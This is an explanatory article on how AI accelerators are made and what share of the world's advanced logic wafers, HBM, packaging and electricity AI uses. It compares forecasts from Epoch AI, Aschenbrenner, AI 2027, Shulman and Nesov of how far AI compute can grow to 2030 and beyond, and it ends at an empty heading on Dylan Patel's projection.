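# How much of the world's chip and power supply AI uses, and how far AI computing can still grow

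## What an AI chip is made of and how AI's share of production is counted

Artificial intelligence runs on computing power, or compute, which is the amount of calculation a system can do or has done. Developers use compute for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit large amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers its users. Both run mostly on AI accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2026 that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024.

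Growth like that can come from factories making more chips of every kind, from a larger share of their output going to AI, or from each chip calculating faster. How long it can last depends a good deal on how much each contributes, because AI's share of output can't rise above 100%.

### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators but do not manufacture them. Design takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The companies then send the layout to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. The main exceptions are chips from China's Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

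Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. TSMC coats it with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a kind of stencil with the pattern for one layer of the circuit. Developing the coating leaves gaps in it, and etching removes the material under them. Hundreds of similar steps build the transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) and then the metal wiring above them.

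The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that print with it. Older machines print the remaining layers using light with longer wavelengths.

The factory produces patterned wafers, which machines cut into rectangles called dies. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component estimates, a wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, depending on their size and how many have defects. The same wafer could hold far more of the small chips used in phones, so estimates of factory output count wafers rather than chips.

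A logic die, the part that calculates, processes numbers faster than ordinary memory can supply them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips, connecting them vertically through the silicon, and placing the stacks right beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. HBM is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%.

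The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and HBM on one base. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), logic and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has six memory stacks around its logic die. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the third generation of CoWoS, which entered volume production in 2026, has room for 12. A failed packaging attempt can ruin both the die and the memory already attached to it. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, about ten weeks pass between finishing a logic wafer and selling the accelerator.

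Accelerators then go into servers, and servers go into racks. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes and about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The heat is too dense for fans to remove, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and equipment outside the building releases it.

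A large site takes around two years to build and needs a connection to the electricity grid, its own power plant, or both. Chips sit idle if they arrive before the site has power. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, describes grid connections as a bottleneck that has pushed companies towards on-site gas turbines.

A shortage at any of these stages holds back the rest, and the main bottleneck changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then HBM. HBM became so scarce that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

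### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Training a recent frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes around 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky writes that this would take about 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second. Manufacturers rate the speed of their chips in FLOP per second.

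Accelerators differ so much in speed that a simple count of them isn't very informative, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines one H100-equivalent as the H100's rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

H100-equivalents are a better guide to capacity for training than for inference, because they are theoretical ratings that ignore memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. According to a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

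A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and each new one fits more transistors into the same space. TSMC's N5 and N3 are its 5 nm and 3 nm generations. These numbers are more names than measurements, since the ASML machines used for both nodes print features of 13 nm. "Advanced logic" means calculating chips made at 5 nm or below, including Nvidia's H100 and B200, which use 4 nm processes from the N5 family.

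A gigawatt is a rate of power use equal to a billion watts, or the power used by 100 million LED bulbs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (2024). A terawatt-hour is an amount of energy equal to a billion kilowatt-hours. The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes*, so one terawatt-hour would supply roughly 95,000 homes for a year.

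A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that real data centres average 60–80% of their capacity, which reduces the total to between 5.3 and 7 terawatt-hours. A power figure may also cover either the chips alone or the whole facility, including networking, cooling and power distribution. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to estimate the facility's.

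### What "AI's share" can mean

People who speak of AI's share of chip production may have any of these totals in mind:

| Share of what | Usual unit | What else is in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Dollars | Every other chip sold, at its selling price |
| Silicon area | Area or wafers, all nodes | Chips for cars, appliances and everything else, on old nodes as well as new |
| Advanced logic | Wafers at 5 nm and below | Processors for phones and PCs, networking chips |
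| HBM | Dollars | Very little outside AI |
| Advanced packaging | CoWoS wafers | Very little outside AI |

These shares differ because AI competes with different buyers for each component. Phone and PC chips already filled the advanced logic lines when accelerators began to need many wafers, so AI started as a small customer there. HBM and CoWoS lines have few other customers, so AI's share of them is close to the maximum. A chip designer short of logic wafers can therefore outbid a phone company for existing ones, while a designer short of HBM mostly has to wait for new capacity.

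Measuring by revenue can also overstate AI's share of production, because AI's share of revenue can be much larger than its share of silicon. A 4 nm wafer, the kind used for H100 dies, costs about $18,500 by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the H100's release price as $34,000. One H100 therefore sold for nearly twice the cost of a wafer that holds dozens of its dies. That price also covers memory, packaging, other parts and profit, so a rise in memory prices would raise AI's revenue share even if AI used no more wafers.

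Counting accelerators also doesn't show how much of each component AI uses, because the amount per chip varies by model. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice the 141 gigabytes in its older H200. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives this kind of difference as the reason for tracking components.

All the totals are indirect estimates. TSMC publishes its revenue for each node but not its wafer numbers, so Epoch AI divides the revenue by an estimated price per wafer. It then scales the result up to a world total by assuming that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity either, so the packaging total relies on industry analysts' figures. For HBM, Epoch AI starts from Micron's public statements about the size of the market in dollars.

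Epoch AI's component estimates cover AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. All other chips are grouped into a remainder, which, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, includes both the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and Apple's phone processors. Leaving Meta's and Microsoft's accelerators out of the AI total makes AI's share look a little too small.

AI's share of chip production is higher if the count includes the general-purpose processors and network switches in AI servers as well as the accelerators. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes all three moving to N3 at the same time, in 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a share for "AI-related" wafers that covers only N3, so it is not comparable with a figure for all advanced logic. TSMC's forecast of the 2030 chip market, as reported in Capacity's *TSMC’s $1.5tn chip forecast signals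 decade of pressure* (2026), combines AI and high-performance computing in one category.

Sales figures also exclude unsold chips, even though making them has already used wafers, memory and packaging. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock, probably for Chinese customers.

### Growth as a product of three factors

Whichever total one picks, the amount of AI compute that factories turn out in a year equals total output, times the fraction that goes to AI, times the computing performance of each unit of output. Comparing one year with another gives the identity:

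**growth in AI compute = growth in total chip output × growth in AI's share of it × growth in performance per unit of output**

In a hypothetical case where the output of advanced wafers rises by 20%, AI's share of them goes from 10% to 15%, and each wafer delivers 40% more computing performance, AI compute grows by 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.4, or about 2.5 times. All three factors must use the same unit. If output is measured in dollars of HBM, the last factor must be performance per dollar of HBM, and multiplying a share of packaging by growth in logic wafers gives a meaningless result. The identity describes new chips, and the total stock in use grows more smoothly because older accelerators keep running.

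Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a similar split but combined chip output and AI's share of it into one factor. He expected AI chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year and chip efficiency by a factor of 1.35, and he projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the early part of this forecast was about right. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by then and accounted for about two-thirds of the world's capacity, which implies a total near 20 million.

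Merging the two hides the fact that AI's share cannot exceed 100%. A share of 10% can grow at most tenfold, and a share of 50% can only double. Once the share stops rising, growth has to come from total output and performance per wafer. These also have physical and economic limits, but those limits can't be calculated from arithmetic alone. Electricity is not part of the identity, but it limits how many finished chips can run.

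### Three views of what comes next

Optimists about supply think compute can keep growing at roughly its recent pace to 2030 and beyond, because producers expand when buyers pay enough. Ostrovsky applies this argument to electricity, reasoning that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

Others expect growth to slow once AI has taken over the chip-making capacity that phones and PCs used to fill, because further growth will then have to wait for new factories. In 2025, Dean expected limits on wafer production to start slowing the growth of AI chip output after 2027.

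A financial argument is that money will run out first. Each tenfold increase in compute costs several times as much as the one before, and if it also brings a smaller gain in ability, investors may stop paying while factories could still produce more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year since 2019. The 2026 evidence on financing is mixed. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that the capital expenditure of five hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. An August case study of Anthropic on the same page concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

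Much of the disagreement is about measurable things, such as how quickly TSMC and the memory makers can add capacity, how quickly power companies can connect new sites, who can pay for the next tenfold increase in compute, and how much more capable that increase would make the models. Another question is how much a slowdown in chips matters if better software can get the same results from less compute.

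## The view that scaling can continue to 2030 and beyond

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Optimists about supply think a shortage of power, chips, data or money could end this growth, but that none clearly will before 2030, as long as the models become useful enough for investors to keep funding them.

### Epoch AI's four limits

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run technically possible in 2030. Its researchers considered four limits: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and latency, meaning the delays that build up during a run because some calculations have to wait for others. They calculated the largest run each limit would allow, assuming that a run would last two to nine months. For power and chips, they also assumed that one developer could get only about 10–40% of the supply. Most of the inputs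 were ranges, so the results are also ranges.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, many US sites linked together | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
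| Latency | Not a supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

All the limits apply at once, so the tightest one sets the maximum size of a training run. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would likely limit them before chip supply did. A run of that size would use 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It would also fit the trend, since the largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and growing fourfold a year for six years multiplies that by about 4,000.

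To estimate the available power, the researchers started with the capacity of all US data centres, which was about 40 gigawatts in 2024. If capacity grew 15% a year, it would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030. They set aside 60 gigawatts for ordinary computing, which left 30 for AI. They guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, giving the run 8 gigawatts.

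They then estimated how much power a training run on trend would need. The run would be 5,000 times larger than the one for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. But they expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. A supply of 8 gigawatts would leave little margin, given how rough the inputs are.

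The chip estimate depends on more assumptions. Packaging and HBM were the bottlenecks in 2024, and their makers had been expanding by 30–100% a year, so Epoch AI assumed that production of AI chips would grow at that rate. It also assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year. It estimated world output of leading-edge wafers at 100,000 to 330,000 a month, growing by 5–20% a year. That adds up to 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030, about 20% of which would go to AI. After allowing for rival developers and for inference, Epoch AI arrived at a median of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

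Wafer supply hardly constrained this calculation, because AI used so few wafers. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 would have taken about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5 nm node. Epoch AI also tried an extreme case in which TSMC gave every wafer at 5 nm and below to AI chips from 2024 onwards, including those that had been going to phones and PCs. This raised the ceiling about tenfold.

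Data was the most uncertain limit. The indexed web holds around 500 trillion tokens of text, and the largest known training sets in 2024 had 15 trillion. Developers get the most from their compute when they enlarge the model and the data together, so 30 times more data supports about 900 times more compute. Text alone would allow 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than the trend requires. Images and video raised the estimate, but nobody knew how much a model would learn from them. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which models generate, because there was still little evidence for it.

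Latency is a distant problem. In training, a model processes each batch of data layer by layer, and the system must adjust the model's internal numbers before the next batch can start. Extra chips can divide the work within a batch, but they can't start the next one early. Bigger batches help only up to a point, and bigger models have more layers to process. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would stop a nine-month run from growing much past 10^31 FLOP, or at most 10^32, unless engineers changed how they connect the chips.

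### What Epoch AI changed in 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached much the same conclusion by a different method. The researchers extended existing trends and looked for good reasons those trends might fail, instead of calculating a ceiling for each input. They expected the largest run of 2030 to use about 10^29 FLOP, on a cluster costing around $200 billion.

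Synthetic data became a main part of the argument that a shortage of data need not stop scaling. Epoch AI now thought developers might exhaust public text before 2027. But new reasoning models learned partly by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, which let developers use compute to generate more training data.

The researchers also no longer expected training runs to keep getting longer. Leading runs seemed to have settled at around two months, because a developer that trains for a year risks losing to one that starts later with better chips and methods. Doing the same calculation in less time takes more power. Epoch AI extended the trend in power use to estimate that the largest run would need about 10 gigawatts, up from its earlier estimate of 6.

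It listed three things that could plausibly move growth off its trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI speeding up AI research, which would make growth faster. It projected that the clusters companies were already planning would keep compute on trend until 2028.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, far less than either forecast projects. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest run would have to grow about 4.5 times a year from now on. Developers rarely publish these figures, though, so there may have been larger runs.

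### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder forecast in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He projected that the largest training cluster would keep growing by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year and that the world's total investment in AI would keep doubling every year. He called the results back-of-the-envelope numbers.

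| Year | Largest cluster (H100-equivalents) | Its power | World AI investment that year | AI's power, as a share of US electricity | AI chips, as a share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | $150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | $500 billion | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 100% | 400% |

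The electricity column compares AI's worldwide use with US generation. The wafer column compares AI's use with TSMC's 2024 output, including its older 7 nm node, so "100%" in 2028 means that AI would use as many wafers as TSMC made in 2024, not that none would be left for phones.

Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion would probably be enough to build AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do. The trillion-dollar cluster would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if that proved harder to build than he expected. He argued that spending on this scale had precedents. AI investment of $1 trillion a year would equal about 3% of US GDP, while British investors put a total of about 40% of a year's GDP into railways over the 1840s.

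He expected power to be the hardest constraint and natural gas to be the solution. He calculated that about 1,200 new wells could fuel a 100-gigawatt cluster, and that 40 rigs could drill them in under a year. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, which is little compared with the cost of the cluster. He thought the obstacles were mostly permitting rules and climate commitments. For chips, TSMC would need dozens of new factories at around $20 billion each, and memory and packaging could bring the total above $1 trillion.

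His 2026 row has held up well. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, then the largest it knew of, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. By November 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 first. In June, Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, which almost exactly matches his trend.

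Investment is well above the $500 billion he expected. Epoch AI described AI capital expenditure in 2026 as approaching $1 trillion a year. His figure for power, 5% of US generation, is an average of about 24 gigawatts, which fits with Epoch AI's July 2026 description of AI as drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. His 25% for wafers also looks reasonable, since *Thoughts on the AI buildout* put Nvidia alone at 20% of TSMC's capacity in 2025, though the two percentages are of different totals. His figure for chip shipments, "10s of millions" of H100-equivalents, was too vague to be much of a test. Google's TPUs accounted for 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

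His forecasts for revenue and training runs were less accurate. He suggested that a big technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, assuming revenue would double every six months. That would have put the leading company at about $40 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was then about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The clusters grew on schedule, but the largest known training run is only about 25 times the size of GPT-4's, and his trend implied 100 times by 2026.

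### The AI 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within three years. In a compute forecast supporting the scenario, Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

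Like Epoch AI, he thought packaging and HBM would determine the pace of growth. He expected their makers to double capacity every year but to lose part of the gain as the chips became harder to build, so he projected growth of 1.65 times a year. He didn't expect a shortage of logic wafers before 2028, because AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023, and even if that use doubled every year, it would reach no more than about 40% of existing capacity by 2027.

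The world total at the end of 2025 was close to his forecast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's first count of over 15 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch's later estimates imply a figure near 20 million. If the stock grows 2.5 times in 2026, in line with quarterly chip sales, it will reach between 38 and 50 million by the end of the year. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about 100 million by the end of 2027.

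He seems to have underestimated AI's power use, allowing 15 gigawatts for all AI data centres in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts before counting the rest of the server and the building. Multiplying by 2.5, as Epoch AI usually does to estimate the power of a whole facility, would give at least 25 gigawatts.

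The forecast for training runs is much further off. Dean predicted that the leading company would finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026, eight times the size of Grok 4's. When the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions that month, it found compute growth mostly on pace, "with the possible exception" of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no company had done a run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it stressed how uncertain that was. Across all its quantitative predictions, progress had been about 65% as fast as forecast.

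One explanation for the gap is that companies were waiting for chips and had changed their methods, in which case larger runs can resume as new sites open. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Companies also found cheaper ways to improve their models than making the initial training run bigger. The sites have kept growing, which supports this explanation. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay that predicts scaling will slow later, calculates that the raw speed of leading training systems was on course to rise about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year.

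### Why high prices should bring more supply

All three forecasts rest on the same economic argument. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that if AI could do even a modest part of their work, it would make sense to invest trillions of dollars in building it. Companies that expect such returns can outbid other buyers for chips and electricity, which gives suppliers both a reason and the money to expand.

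AI doesn't have to replace every worker to pay off. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Microsoft Office had around 350 million paid subscribers. If a third paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that would bring in about $140 billion a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI could add 7–10% to GDP if it doubled output on half of all remote-work tasks.

The industry could also pay for most of the expansion itself. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have covered TSMC's spending on factories and equipment over the previous three years. Chip buyers could therefore finance a much faster expansion if TSMC were willing to build it. Power costs less than the chips. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a developer who had to pay for its own gas-fired power would add about 20% to its hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030 as chips became cheaper relative to the electricity they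 use.

Events since 2024 have supported this reasoning. Spending grew faster than Aschenbrenner expected, even though his forecast was aggressive. Epoch AI had suggested that investors would be convinced if a model like GPT-5 brought in over $20 billion in its first year, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI's total revenue was running at about that rate.

### The assumptions most open to challenge

High prices can persuade suppliers to build factories and power lines, but construction takes time. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital expenditure grew by 15% a year, while its wafer capacity grew by only 8%. Epoch AI calculated that even if TSMC raised its spending by 50% a year, capacity would grow by about 27%. Suppliers may also doubt that demand will last. Aschenbrenner thought the biggest obstacle might be TSMC "not even trying", because in 2024 the company expected demand for AI servers to grow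 by 50% a year, a forecast he considered far too low.

Power has similar delays. US transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, and new power plants have recently waited around five years for a grid connection. Epoch AI also notes that larger data centres tend to take longer to build. xAI finished the original Colossus in 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. If each tenfold increase takes longer to build than the one before, growth will slow even with unlimited money. There is no clear sign of this yet. Quarterly chip sales grew at a rate of about 6x per year in 2023 and 2.5x per year since, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of further slowing.

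The optimists expect the largest training run to grow much faster than the world's supply of compute. This is a more serious weakness because it follows from their own numbers. In 2025 Epoch AI forecast a 1,000-fold increase in the largest run by 2030, while total capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, or about 64-fold over five years. A leading run used about 2.5% of the world's AI compute at the time. If runs stay the same length, that share would have to rise to nearly 40%, the top of the range that Epoch AI had thought possible in 2024. Dean's forecast also depends on a rising share, with the leading company's portion of world compute growing from about 5% in 2024 to as much as 20% in 2027.

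OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and taking a rising share of the total can sustain their growth for a few years. Epoch AI argued in 2026 that once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend on how fast chip production grows. It said that speeding up production when the industry already spends nearly $1 trillion a year "would require dramatic economic changes".

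## The view that growth slows once AI has used up the spare supply

Some forecasters think AI computing's recent growth came partly from AI companies outbidding phone and PC makers for existing factory capacity. They expect much slower growth once AI has taken over that capacity, even if demand stays strong.

The spare supply is mostly in advanced logic. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12% of the world's advanced logic output in 2025, but over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. As memory and packaging suppliers expanded, designers could claim more logic wafers from existing production lines. Once AI chips fill those lines, growth will need new logic factories as well.

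### What happens when the share stops rising

A simple example, using assumed rates rather than forecasts, shows how large the slowdown could be. In it, AI's share of advanced logic starts at 12% and doubles every year, total wafer output grows 17% a year, and each new year's wafers deliver 35% more computing performance. AI compute then multiplies by 2 × 1.17 × 1.35, or about 3.2, each year. Once the share can't rise any further, the factor of 2 drops out and AI compute multiplies by about 1.6 each year.

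| Year | AI's share of wafers | Total wafers (year 0 = 100) | Wafers left for other buyers | AI compute made that year (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 100 | 88 | 1 |
| 1 | 24% | 117 | 89 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 48% | 137 | 71 | 10 |
| 3 | 96% | 160 | 6 | 32 |
| 4 | 96% | 187 | 7 | 50 |
| 5 | 96% | 219 | 9 | 79 |

AI compute takes two years to grow tenfold at the faster rate and five at the slower one. AI's rising share of the supply multiplies its compute by eight over the three years, and that gain can't be repeated.

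Other buyers lose none of their supply in the first year, because growth in total output covers what AI takes, but they lose almost all of it in the third year. Phone makers would surely bid up the price of wafers before that happened, so a real slowdown would probably start earlier and be more gradual. If AI's share stopped at 60%, for example, the fast phase would last a little over two years.

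The example also assumes faster growth than the industry has had. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, with the other assumptions unchanged, AI's share would take about four and a half years to reach 96%, and the fast phase would end around 2030 instead of 2028.

Growth in the total stock of chips in use would slow later than growth in the output of new chips. In the example, if output had been growing 3.2-fold a year for some time and no chips retired, the stock would still double in the first year after the share stopped rising.

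### Earlier versions of the argument

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 (*Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*). Nvidia had accounted for less than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and most of that wasn't for AI chips. He concluded that existing factories could make over ten times as many AI chips if they switched from other products. That would be enough for a $100 billion training run, but a trillion-dollar run would need new factories.

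Shulman applied the same reasoning to people, since physicists and computer scientists from other fields had also been moving into AI. He called this rapid redirection of resources "a one-time thing". Afterwards, further growth would depend on the economy and the population growing. This was one reason he thought advanced AI was much more likely to arrive within about ten years than in any later decade.

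In *Slowdown After 2028*, LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov reached a similar conclusion from the cost of training systems. He calculated that the cost of a leading system was growing by a factor of 2.35 a year, which would take it to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Training systems were on course to become 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take until about 2050.

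A commenter on the essay redid the calculation using chip supply. AI was using 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity, so much of its growth came from one-time gains. After those ended, the commenter expected chip output to grow 1.3 times a year and performance 1.2 times, or 1.56 times combined. Nesov then allowed for some continued growth in spending, which brought his own rate to about 1.55 and his date forward to 2045. Both rates are close to the 1.6 in the example above, but this isn't strong confirmation, because they came out of one conversation and neither person derived them from evidence about factory construction.

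Other commenters disagreed about whether chips would keep improving at the old rate. Chip companies fund research from their sales, so if spending on AI chips levelled off, performance per wafer might improve more slowly. Nesov replied that past data didn't clearly show such a link. If the link exists, the 35% in the example is too high for the years after the share stops rising.

In autumn 2026, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* described a similar slowdown in the growth of model size, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Nesov thought models with 2 trillion parameters were possible in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and expected 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. On these estimates, each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. They are rough guesses, because the leading developers don't publish the size of their models.

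### How much AI compute the leading developers use

Leading developers can also grow by taking over AI chips that other organisations use. Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

He started with OpenAI's disclosure that the power capacity of the data centres it rents rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. He converted the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the mix of chips Nvidia sold in those years. He put Anthropic at 1 million or more, based partly on an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The known chips at xAI's Colossus sites and some smaller sites came to 600,000–700,000.

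Calculating a share also requires a world total. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or waiting for installation. About 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to start work, or about 12 million if they take two. Most of the gap between 20% and 30% comes from uncertainty about installation rather than about the three companies.

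In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) replaced these figures with estimates for five developers, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, renamed after SpaceX bought it). The table gives the median estimates in H100-equivalents, with figures for 2024 from Epoch AI's documentation. The estimates count the chips each developer uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns them.

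| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |

The new medians for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI add up to 3.5 million, or 22–30% of the working total of 12–16 million, so the May estimate for these companies holds up. The essay also concluded that all five developers together probably used less than half. Their new figures add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so there may be less left for them to take over than the essay suggested.

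The five's combined computing power grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. The growth figure is least reliable for Google and Meta, which don't disclose how they divide their chips between AI labs and other work. Epoch AI called its 2024 figure for DeepMind's share of Google's compute "a fairly unprincipled guess". OpenAI's compute grew more than fourfold, based on the company's own disclosures.

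The rest of the world's AI compute has many uses. Meta and Google run large models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show, and at Meta these models may use about half of the company's AI chips. Smaller developers train their own language models, cloud companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download, and other systems generate video or are used in biology.

On this view, the leading AI companies could soon use up the spare supply. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. Once little spare supply is left, growing fourfold a year would require the industry to more than double its capital expenditure annually, even with chips getting cheaper. Progress would probably continue, since chips would still improve and even constant spending would add to the stock of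 compute for years.

There were signs in 2026 that the leading developers were already competing for existing capacity. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% by May. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on cloud compute in 2025. Because this deal only moved chips from one leading developer to another, it let Anthropic grow without raising the five developers' combined share, but they can't all grow this way.

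### Dylan Patel's projection to 2028

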